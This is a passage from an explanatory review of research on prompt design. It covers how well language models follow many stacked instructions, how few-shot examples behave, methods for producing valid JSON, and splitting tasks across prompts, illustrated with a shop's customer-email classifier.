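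The real models differ almost as much. At eight rules, GPT-5.5 obeyed 80% of individual instructions and Claude 4.7 Opus 66%, while eleven of the fifteen models were below 50%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, nearly twenty times the pooled prediction. Part of the remaining gap comes from differences between rules. Models avoided a forbidden word in 90% of checks but hit an exact word count in at most 15%, so the chance of obeying every rule in a prompt that happens to contain eight easy ones is much higher than the chance calculated from the average. Some of the gap also comes from failures that occur together. A refusal usually breaks every rule at once, and GPT-5.2 refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that it failed.

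An earlier experiment by Harada and colleagues (2025), which Kutomanov summarises, used prompts with up to ten compatible instructions. With ten, GPT-4o obeyed 85% of the individual instructions and obeyed all ten in 21% of its answers. If its success on each instruction were independent of the others, it would obey all ten in about 20% of answers.

A developer who needs every rule to hold can combine only a few. GPT-5.5's joint rate fell below half at seven rules, and for twelve of the fifteen models this happened at three or fewer. Models had the most trouble with rules they had to track throughout the answer. When every word had to be different, answers earned an average partial score of 79%, but only 28% passed. Compliance with rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about particular words or letters.

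These limits also depend on the model's settings. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, because it had been using up the smaller allowance on reasoning. The limits also change quickly between model versions. At eight rules, GPT-5.2 followed 23% of individual instructions and GPT-5.5 followed 80%. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference came from better instruction-following and how much from fewer refusals, but both are changes in the model, since the prompts were the same.

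### Longer lists, formats and places

Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) tested prompts with up to 500 instructions. According to Kutomanov, each instruction asked for one particular word in a business report, and with all 500, the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words. Most errors were omissions. The best model still followed about 340 instructions, far more than in the tests above, and the kind of instruction probably explains most of the difference. Including one word rarely prevents a model from including another, whereas a limit on sentence length affects everything it writes.

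Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked whether the presentation of a list matters. Each prompt asked for a short essay and contained 10 to 160 rules. Five were always present, among them a word range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The same rules appeared as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The joint pass rates, averaged over all presentations, were:

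| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 35B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% | 73% | 59% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% | 45% | 35% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

At 120 and 160 rules, not one answer from any model passed.

The zeros make the models look worse than they are, because a model can obey the great majority of a long list of rules and still almost never obey all of them. If failures were independent, Sonnet's 24% at forty rules would correspond to obeying each rule about 96.5% of the time. At that rate, it would obey all the rules in a list of eighty only 6% of the time.

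Format usually had little effect. Per-instruction pass rates for markdown and plain text were usually within about two percentage points of each other. The most consistent difference was in Qwen 35B, which did better with plain text than with markdown at five of the six list lengths, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. The exception was Gemini. At forty rules, prose lowered its pass rate by 18 points compared with plain text, and many of the affected answers contained a fragment of the model's internal checking instead of an essay, which happened with no other model.

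Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message made a larger difference, but the direction varied by model. At 160 rules it helped Haiku by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B by 5.1, hurt Gemini by 8.7 and Qwen 27B by 1.8, and made no clear difference to Sonnet. Developers can test both placements with little effort, and they need to, because they can't predict from Eliav's results which will work better for a new model.

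The evidence on a rule's position in the list is also mixed. Purpura and colleagues found that some models favor the first requirements and others the last. Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and found almost no relation between position and success, though averaging over models could hide opposite biases. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found no difference between early and late rules in short lists, more errors on late rules at around 150 to 200 rules, and little difference again in the longest lists, where errors occurred everywhere. Kutomanov's measurements on GPT-4o mini fit this fairly well, since position had almost no effect for the first eight rules and a noticeable effect only much further down. For a prompt with a dozen rules, position is probably a minor concern. Ordering the rules by difficulty may matter more, since Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that models did better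 when the hard constraints came first.

### The shape of the decline

All of these studies agree that compliance falls as rules accumulate, but they describe different curves.

| Study | Rules in one prompt | What it measures | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | 10–500 words to include | Single instructions | Flat then steep, straight, or exponential, depending on the model |
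| *Instruction Stacking Collapse* | 1–20 mixed rules, some contradictory | Single instructions | S-curve for two models, decline from the start for the third |
| Vasileva | 1–12 compatible rules | Single instructions | Constant percentage lost with each rule |
| Eliav | 10–160 mostly word rules | Whole answers | Near zero by 80 |
| Kutomanov | 1–128 word replacements | Single replacements | Constant loss with each doubling of the list |

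If a model's performance stays flat up to some threshold, a developer can add rules freely below it. If each rule instead causes a constant percentage loss, every rule lowers performance, starting with the first. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* finds an S-curve for Sonnet and GPT-5-mini on advice but something closer to a straight line on code, so the shape can vary by task for the same model.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. A joint pass rate can drop steeply while the per-instruction rate declines gently. The tested ranges also differ, and none of the formulas seems safe to use outside its own range. Extended to 100 rules, Vasileva's formula would predict that models obey about one instruction in 4,300, which is absurd given the 68% result for 500 words. Even within the tested range, ten of the fifteen models did better at twelve rules than their fitted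 curves predicted.

In October 2026, Kutomanov argued that the number of rules is a poor measure of load in ordinary tests because the rules differ in difficulty and interfere with one another. Kutomanov's alternative test makes the rules as uniform as possible. A model receives a meaningless string of common nouns and a list of rules such as "lake → stone", and must replace each listed word wherever it occurs. Each replacement is either right or wrong, and no rule affects another. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 642,430 replacements.

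The analysis uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct replacement. With everything else equal, each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds by 0.43. Starting from 95%, one doubling would reduce the success rate to about 92.5%. Extra rules lowered the success rate even when the list was short. Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of rules at which the success rate falls to a chosen level, and estimates it at 37 to 38 rules for a 95% success rate when the text is otherwise undemanding. With 256 rules, the model completely lost the structure of the text in all nine attempts.

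Even in this simple task, the number of rules alone predicts little. With eight rules and a text made up only of the eight words they covered, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right. With the same eight rules and a text of 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. The rules applied less often in the second text. The shop's rules apply to every email, so by this measure they may be harder to follow than a longer list of rules for rare cases.

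### Repairing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions at the end of the prompt. Kutomanov reports that in experiments by Mittal (2026) with up to five format requirements at once, this often restored joint compliance to between 90% and 100%. It adds only a few tokens, but nobody in these studies has shown that it works for twenty or more instructions.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* tests a more elaborate method called an instruction compiler. In a single call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the stack before use. It groups the instructions by category, merges those that overlap, states which has priority when two conflict, and places format rules last. It produces a numbered checklist that ends with a reminder to verify every item. The developer can reuse this checklist for all later requests.

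On stacks of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's per-instruction rate by 11.0 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's rate changed by −1.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At twenty instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 20% to 32%, while lengthening the prompt or sorting the instructions by category added only about one point, so the gain seems to come from the rewrite's wording. Sonnet's rate at twenty instructions fell from 63% to about 50% when the researchers padded or sorted the stack, and to 56% with the rewrite, so a strong model can also be quite sensitive to rearrangement.

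The researchers suggest that strong models already infer the structure of a messy list without help. In a smaller comparison of nine models from three companies, the rewrite again helped weaker models more, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between the original pass rate and the gain. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the gain is the new pass rate minus the original one. The baseline was a raw list of instructions rather than a prompt written by a skilled person, so a developer who writes carefully might already get most of the benefit.

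The researchers had predicted that the compiler would recover at least half of the loss, but it didn't do so for any model. A rewrite that keeps every instruction also can't help when two instructions are impossible to follow together. The researchers propose a version that drops the less important instruction and tells the developer, which would at least make the failure visible.

Vasileva found that asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference compared with a prompt of equal length without the planning step, and GPT-5.5 got slightly worse. A second call in which the model checked and revised its answer raised the joint rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Taking the best of five attempts helped more, by up to 24 points, but only about two-fifths as much as it would if the attempts failed independently,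 because a model tends to fail the same prompt each time. This method also needs a program that can recognise a correct answer, which the shop lacks for its urgency rule.

### What synthetic rules leave out

Nearly all of these numbers come from rules that researchers chose because a program can check them. Using another model to judge the answers can be badly misleading. In the experiment by Harada and colleagues, a judge model passed 66% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed 21%. But programs check only the literal wording of a rule. When Vasileva asked for code blocks, 82% of the passing answers contained empty ones. Programs also make mistakes. An audit of an earlier version of Vasileva's test disputed about a tenth of the recorded failures, including answers that avoided a forbidden letter but failed because a closing note named it. Vasileva has since corrected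 most of these errors.

A deeper problem is that adding a rule usually changes the task. Kutomanov cites a limit of 79 characters per line of code, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 97% of the time when it was the only rule but 2% of the time when combined with five other style rules. These data can't show whether the model lost track of the limit or the other rules made it much harder to meet. The word-replacement test avoids this ambiguity, but only by removing everything that makes a prompt useful, and so far it has covered only one old model.

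Random stacks are also unrealistic because they can combine plainly contradictory instructions. Few developers would ask for at most 50 and at least 150 words, though prompts that several people edit over months may well contain subtler contradictions. Real rules also tend to support a common purpose, which could make them easier to follow together, but many require judgement, which could make them harder. The shop's rule about danger requires judgement, and none of the program-checked tests contains a rule like it.

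AgentIF, a 2025 test that Kutomanov describes, takes its instructions from working agent applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. The test relies partly on a judge model, and the models it tested are now old, but its results make it unlikely that strange rules alone explain the low joint rates.

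## Experiments on examples and required output formats

A prompt usually contains more than rules. The shop can also include worked examples, and it needs every answer in JSON for its database. Researchers tested examples and output formats before they tested stacked rules, and some of the best-known early findings hold only partly for current models.

### What a set of examples conveys

An example in a prompt shows the model the task, the possible answers, the usual kind of input and the form of the output. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried to separate these effects by replacing the labels in the examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, typical inputs and the overall layout. Even replacing the labels with random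 English words worked better than leaving them out.

Labels can still matter. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) in which larger models learned new pairings of inputs and labels from the prompt. Models also know tasks like judging a film review from pretraining, so they may need examples only to recognise the task. But the shop's practice of filing a sparking kettle under "fault", even if the customer wants a refund, is a local convention, so a wrong label there would probably do more damage.

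Correctly labelled examples can also lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 sentences labelled positive or negative, then rewrote some or all of them to reverse their meaning ("I can say" became "I can't say") and corrected the labels to match. When all 32 were rewritten, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less, so the models probably picked up a misleading pattern from the rewritten sentences. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

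Small models also tend to copy an answer that every example shares. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this with simple tasks in which the correct answer to the final question broke the pattern. On letter counting, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% accuracy throughout its pretraining, while the 32B version did the actual task more often. If the shop's five examples are all faults, a small model may label everything a fault.

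### What a written description is worth

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure how many examples a task description is worth. If a description plus n examples gives the same error as n + 10 examples alone, the description is worth ten examples.

They first work this out for an ideal Bayesian predictor that has to learn d unknown numbers. Suppose a description gives an estimate of each number with precision c, the inverse of its variance. If the predictor knows little else, a description that is certainly about the right task is worth about

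c + d + 1

examples. If it is relevant only with probability p, its value before any examples is about p²d, however precise it is. In their illustration, with d = 5 and c = 100, the description is worth 106 examples if it is certainly relevant, but only 4.7 if there is a 10% chance that it isn't. After 100 examples, the value of the doubtful description rises to 83.5, because the examples provide evidence of whether it applies.

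They then tested language models on a simpler problem, which was to predict the next number in a list. The numbers varied around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and the description gave an estimate m of that mean with its own standard deviation. The ideal prediction is

(c · m + n · ȳ) / (c + n)

where ȳ is the average of the n numbers shown, and c is now the ratio of the two variances. If the description says 510 with a standard deviation of 30, c is 60²/30² = 4. After two numbers that average 540, the prediction should be 520.

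With a standard deviation of 10, the description is worth about 35 examples to the ideal predictor. Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of that value from it. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal predictor. A model that answers immediately may therefore give a precise instruction too little weight compared with examples. But ordinary instructions don't include a measure of their precision, so the result may not apply to the shop's rules.

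### Choosing and ordering a few examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same examples in a prompt could move accuracy from nearly the best known result to the level of random guessing. A good order for one model didn't carry over to another. In one case from *OptiSeq* (2025), Llama-3-8B had to choose a sequence of software calls. It chose correctly with three of the six possible orders of its examples and wrongly with the other three. The model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong outputs, so its confidence didn't show which orders had worked.

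The effect of example position also differs by model. When Qiu and colleagues put 28 rewritten examples last, next to the question, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1%, compared with 70.1% when the examples came first. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to small models relying on recent text. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.8% with the rewritten examples last and 85.2% with them first, so this explanation doesn't fit every small model.

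No single number of examples is best either. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed and mistaken assignments, averaged over the categories.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
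| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

These figures can't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because each column uses one fixed set of examples, sorted by category, and one or two examples can't show all four categories. The scoring program also missed labels inside wordier answers at first, which made Llama 3.3 70B look much worse. Correcting this raised the model's scores by up to 206%.

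Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, had small models judge whether one sentence follows from another. A few examples that represented each class worked as well as larger sets, or better. When the models got only one example, its label made a significant difference for most of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether retrieving examples that resemble the input works better than choosing them at random. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that read both images and text, found almost no difference between the two. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples came from problems that the model sometimes got wrong, so their solutions were long. The paper attributes the drop to both the length and distraction from the question. Short,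 typical examples are probably a safer start for the shop than its most difficult emails.

### Hundreds of examples

Current models can take far more examples in a prompt than GPT-3 could. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) cites studies in which hundreds or even thousands of examples worked substantially better than a few. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Bertsch and colleagues found that performance kept improving with more examples, especially on tasks with many possible labels, and that the order of the examples mattered less. The early results on order may therefore matter least to developers who can use the longest prompts.

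More examples don't always help. *AdapShot* also reports work by Zou and colleagues, who distinguished tasks where a model can rely on the most similar examples from tasks where it has to learn from all of them. Models coped with 64,000 tokens when similar examples were enough, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to learn from all of them.

Cost also limits how many examples a prompt can include. If each of the shop's examples takes 150 tokens, 500 of them add 75,000 tokens to every request. The provider can cache the model's computations for a block of text that never changes, which makes repeated use cheaper. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines a large cached set with a few examples chosen for each input. This approach matched or beat the best alternative selection method and cut the cost by up to a factor of ten.

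### Whether reasoning models still need examples

Worked solutions in the prompt can lower the accuracy of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models solved problems similar to each test question, with high-quality reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

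The researchers identify two causes. Models copied steps from an example that looked similar to the problem but had a different structure, and they failed to transfer the useful part of its method. In one case, the example had a rule against adjacent pairs and the question had a rule against three in a row, but the model applied the rule about pairs. When models first extracted general advice from the example and then solved the problem without seeing the example, they were more accurate than when they answered directly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose from 34% to 48%.

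These models were small or are now old, and newer results are less discouraging. Qiu and colleagues gave models eight worked examples of hard logic problems. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 82.0% to 87.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, but fell slightly for Gemma 4 31B, from 87.3% to 85.9%.

Examples also remain useful when the instruction leaves the task unclear. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to complete a pattern that depended on a hidden arrangement of fruit names, with reasoning switched off or set low. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples, and stronger models generally gained substantially. The shop probably gains most from examples that show its conventions, such as how it distinguishes refunds from faults, and least from examples that demonstrate skills the model already has.

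### When examples contradict the instruction

Developers often revise a rule and forget to update the examples, which can leave the two in conflict. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested an extreme form of this conflict. The user asked for one behaviour, such as answering in a certain language, but up to 50 prewritten model replies then showed a different one. Across 13 models and 16 instructions, average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, and standard capability scores hardly predicted them. Developers therefore can't assume that a stronger model will follow the written rule over the examples.

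Much weaker evidence can also undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". Averaged over 870 word pairs, this raised the probability of the substitute word in a fitting sentence from 0% to 59%. Adding one sentence that used the original word normally, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", switched the model's preference back. The same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction. The test covers only one fairly small model and an unnatural kind of rule, but it suggests that text can act as an example even when nobody intended it to.

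A model shouldn't always side with the instruction, because the instruction, rather than the examples, may be out of date. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by stating that their description had a 10% chance of being wrong. The description was then worth 5.0 examples to the ideal predictor, and nearly all of that value came from checking the description against the numbers shown. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning, but without it the description was worth only about 1 example to them. The shop's prompt doesn't say how likely each rule is to be wrong, so it is safer to correct the examples than to rely on the model to settle the conflict.

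### Examples in place of instruction tuning

Most current models have had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prompt could replace this tuning for a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general rules and three fixed examples of good answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. With it, base Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5, while the version fine-tuned by its developer scored 4.44. They concluded that when the base model is strong, tuning may matter less than people had believed.

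*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), a reply from researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, compared URIAL with instruction tuning on MT-Bench, which includes a follow-up question after each first answer. URIAL did significantly worse than tuned models on the follow-ups, possibly because its examples contain no multi-turn conversations. The researchers also found that some base models could follow instructions without examples if the token-sampling settings were right, so the examples don't fully account for URIAL's performance. They concluded that examples are a workable substitute for tuning mainly when training data are scarce.

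In later tests, examples did not help base models consistently. *FewMMBench* found that examples helped base models much more than tuned models, sometimes by more than ten points. But in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), examples raised the score of the base version of Qwen3-8B on medical calculations from 52% to 72% and lowered Llama-3B's from 62% to 46%. These scores count a question as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct, a far more lenient standard than the shop needs.

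### Three ways to get valid JSON

The shop can ask for JSON in the prompt, constrain the decoder, or fine-tune the model on the format.

Asking is the cheapest, but its success depends heavily on the model and on the schema, the formal description of the fields and their permitted values. Constrained decoding adds a check before every token. In the version that Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe, it works like this:

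1. Software reads the record so far and works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
2. The model computes its usual probabilities.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws a token, adds it to the record and starts again, until the record is complete.

If m_t is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, step 3 is

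new P(t) = m_t · P(t) / Σ_s m_s · P(s)

Suppose the model has written the order number and has to fill in the category for the kettle. It gives "complaint" a probability of 0.50, "fault" 0.30, "refund" 0.15, "other" 0.04 and "delivery" 0.01. The schema doesn't allow "complaint", so the other probabilities double, and "fault" rises to 0.60. Once the category is written, only the closing quotation mark, the comma and the field name "urgent" can follow, so the software can insert them without running the model for each token. After that it allows only true or false, and the model's probabilities alone determine which is written.

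The method can distort the answer because it checks only one token ahead. Suppose the category begins with "re" 60% of the time and is "fault" the other 40%. After "re", the model would write "repair" 95% of the time and "refund" 5%. "Repair" is not a category, but "re" is an allowed start, so 60% of the records are labeled "refund". If the software discarded whole invalid answers instead, only 0.03/0.43, or 7%, of the remaining answers would be "refund". Several research groups have designed decoders that come closer to this result, but they need more computation.

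*Think Inside the JSON* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning can significantly improve adherence to a format, but is expensive and may make the model rigid outside its training data. Reinforcement learning can use a validator to score outputs, and *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one that gives partial credit. Under the group scoring that Tiwari and colleagues use, pass-or-fail scores would give the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, because every score would equal the average. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), the partial-credit method did better than standard supervised fine-tuning.

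These means can also overlap, since the developers of Llama 3.1, as Geng and colleagues point out, had fine-tuned it to follow JSON schemas.

### Validity, coverage and speed

*JSONSchemaBench* contains about 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. Geng and colleagues measured how often each tool accepted a schema and then produced a valid answer. They ran the open-source tools on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, with two examples in the prompt. OpenAI's service used its own model, so its results aren't directly comparable.

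| Method | Function calls | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking only | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

The guarantee of constrained decoding therefore holds only for schemas that the software fully supports. OpenAI's service rejected most of the larger schemas, but at least 92% of its answers were valid on the ones it accepted. Outlines did worse on the larger schemas than simply asking the model for the format, mainly because it ran out of time. XGrammar accepted at least as many of the schemas in the table as any other tool, but often enforced them only in part. In a separate test suite covering 45 schema features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid answer for 38 features,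 while Guidance did so for only one. These results are from early 2025, and a four-field record like the shop's is much easier than most of the schemas in the table.

Constraints can make generation faster or slower. On function calls, Llama-3.1-8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without a constraint, 6.4 with Guidance, which inserts forced tokens directly, and about 30 with Llama.cpp or Outlines. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema, which matters less for an application that always uses the same schema.

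### The dispute over reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Will Kurt, who works on constrained decoding, replied that the comparison used poor prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran three of the disputed tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with Kurt's prompts. Every constrained decoder did at least as well as unconstrained decoding, and one of them, Guidance, raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 80.1% to 83.8%.

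However, the answers in that test were all meant to be JSON objects, so it seems to compare constrained JSON with unconstrained JSON, while Tam and colleagues compared fixed formats with free text. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Models answered the same questions in free text, in a requested format without a constraint, and in that format with a constraint. On mathematics, science and logic, the request alone lowered the scores of six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) by an average of 3.9 points, and the constraint lowered them by another 1.6, so most of the loss came from the prompt.

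The requested formats had a field for reasoning before the answer, so the loss didn't come from forcing models to answer immediately. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and that correct answers were most likely to become wrong when their length changed a lot. Performance also fell on tasks other than reasoning. When one model had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, its writing score fell by 15.7 points from 62.3, and removing the markup before judging made little difference.

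Newer commercial models mostly avoid the problem. When Lee and colleagues requested a format without constraining the decoder, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average than in free text, in some cases mainly because of gains on logic puzzles. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that the same prompting technique can be harmless for strong models and severely harmful for weak ones. Tam and colleagues identified a real loss in performance, but it doesn't seem inherent to structured output. Nobody outside the companies knows whether training on formats, better training in general or scale removed it.

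Training for one format may not carry over to others. When a constraint enforced XML, which also uses labelled fields, GPT-5.4 nano solved 29.5% of mathematics problems, while the older GPT-5 nano solved 86.7% with the same prompt. The newer model often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of calculating. This problem did not occur with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training had concentrated on JSON.

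When a required format makes a model perform worse, the best remedy is to let it answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened only two. Reasoning before the formatted answer improved 43 but worsened 11. Both methods use extra tokens, and the shop may need neither, since Lee and colleagues expect format requirements to have a smaller effect on simple extraction.

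### Valid but wrong

Across their open-weight models, Lee and colleagues found that constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text. They extracted answers even from malformed outputs, so validity alone did not raise the accuracy score. A program that rejects malformed records would have received many more usable answers with constrained decoding, though they would have been no more likely to be correct.

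*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports similar limits when models write out data they are given. On its hardest case, a company record, models got 18.6% right at the first attempt with plain JSON and 21.9% with a constraint. The constraint greatly helped some weak models, but the accuracy of one large model, Hermes-4-405B, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% across all cases. A developer should therefore measure validity and correctness separately, as *The Constraint Tax* (2026) does by logging whether each output parses and whether its answer is right.

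For the kettle email, the model could return this:

`{"order": "48213", "category": "refund", "urgent": false, "summary": "Customer wants a refund for a kettle."}`

The record would pass any schema check because every field is present, every value is permitted, and the summary is short enough, but it files the fault as a refund and leaves out the danger. Constraining the format also removes a possible warning, since a malformed answer is sometimes a sign that the model was doing the task poorly. The shop would have to compare a sample of its records with the emails to catch this error.

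## Experiments on splitting a task into several prompts

Splitting a task over several calls gives each call fewer instructions to follow, but each call may also see less of the task. Experiments have produced both a notable success and some very large losses.

The developer can fix the stages in advance, as the shop does with its three calls, or have a model plan them for each input. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys both approaches. Fixed stages need no planning by the model and let the developer insert checks for known weaknesses, but they can't adapt to an unusual input. Having the model plan the stages allows for such inputs, though the plan may skip a necessary step or add irrelevant ones.

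### Two designs from 2022

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model break a problem into simpler subquestions and then answer them in order. The prompt for each subquestion contains worked examples, all earlier subquestions with their answers, and the subquestion itself. The final subquestion is the original problem.

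"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" compares least-to-most prompting with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in one go. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words after seeing examples with only two and three words. With four words, least-to-most prompting got 94% right and chain of thought 84%. With twelve words, the figures were 74% and 32%. On SCAN, a test that turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%.

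Both of these tasks can be divided almost mechanically. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. It rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with five or more steps and fell slightly on two-step problems. This test put the plan and the solution into a single call, so it measures the effect of planning rather than of separate prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed once a person supplied the right subquestions, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding those subquestions. They add that a prompt that teaches the model to split up problems in one domain usually doesn't work in another.

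*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) separated the stages more strictly. A prompt called the decomposer has the model write a short program whose steps go to other prompts, called handlers. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", one handler splits the name into words, another takes the first letter of each word, and a third joins the letters. The decomposer's input includes the original question and all the answers so far, but a handler's input contains only its own examples and its subtask. A handler can also be ordinary software, such as a search engine.

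To test whether the separation itself helped, Khot and colleagues wrote the same letter-by-letter procedure into a single prompt. The separate prompts were more accurate, staying close to 100% on longer lists while the single prompt's accuracy fell. On arithmetic, they used a much simpler split, in which a second call read the final answer out of the model's reasoning. This raised accuracy from 78% to 95% on one test and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. In many cases the model had already reached the right answer, but a program that searched for the words "answer is" had missed it.

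These scores come from versions of GPT-3 and are of historical interest only. The designs matter because both keep the original question available throughout. Least-to-most prompting includes all the earlier steps in each new prompt, and Decomposed Prompting keeps the question with the decomposer.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task as far as possible by using a separate call for every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At the time, leading models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded reliably only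 up to five or six disks.

MAKER made every move correctly with gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without built-in reasoning. Each move works like this:

1. A program writes a prompt with the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model answers with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or malformed.
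4. The program collects answers to the same prompt until one of them has k more votes than any other.
5. The winning move and position go into the prompt for the next step.

The strategy is for the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise, the model should make the only legal move that involves a different disk.

To calculate the effect of voting, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

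p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

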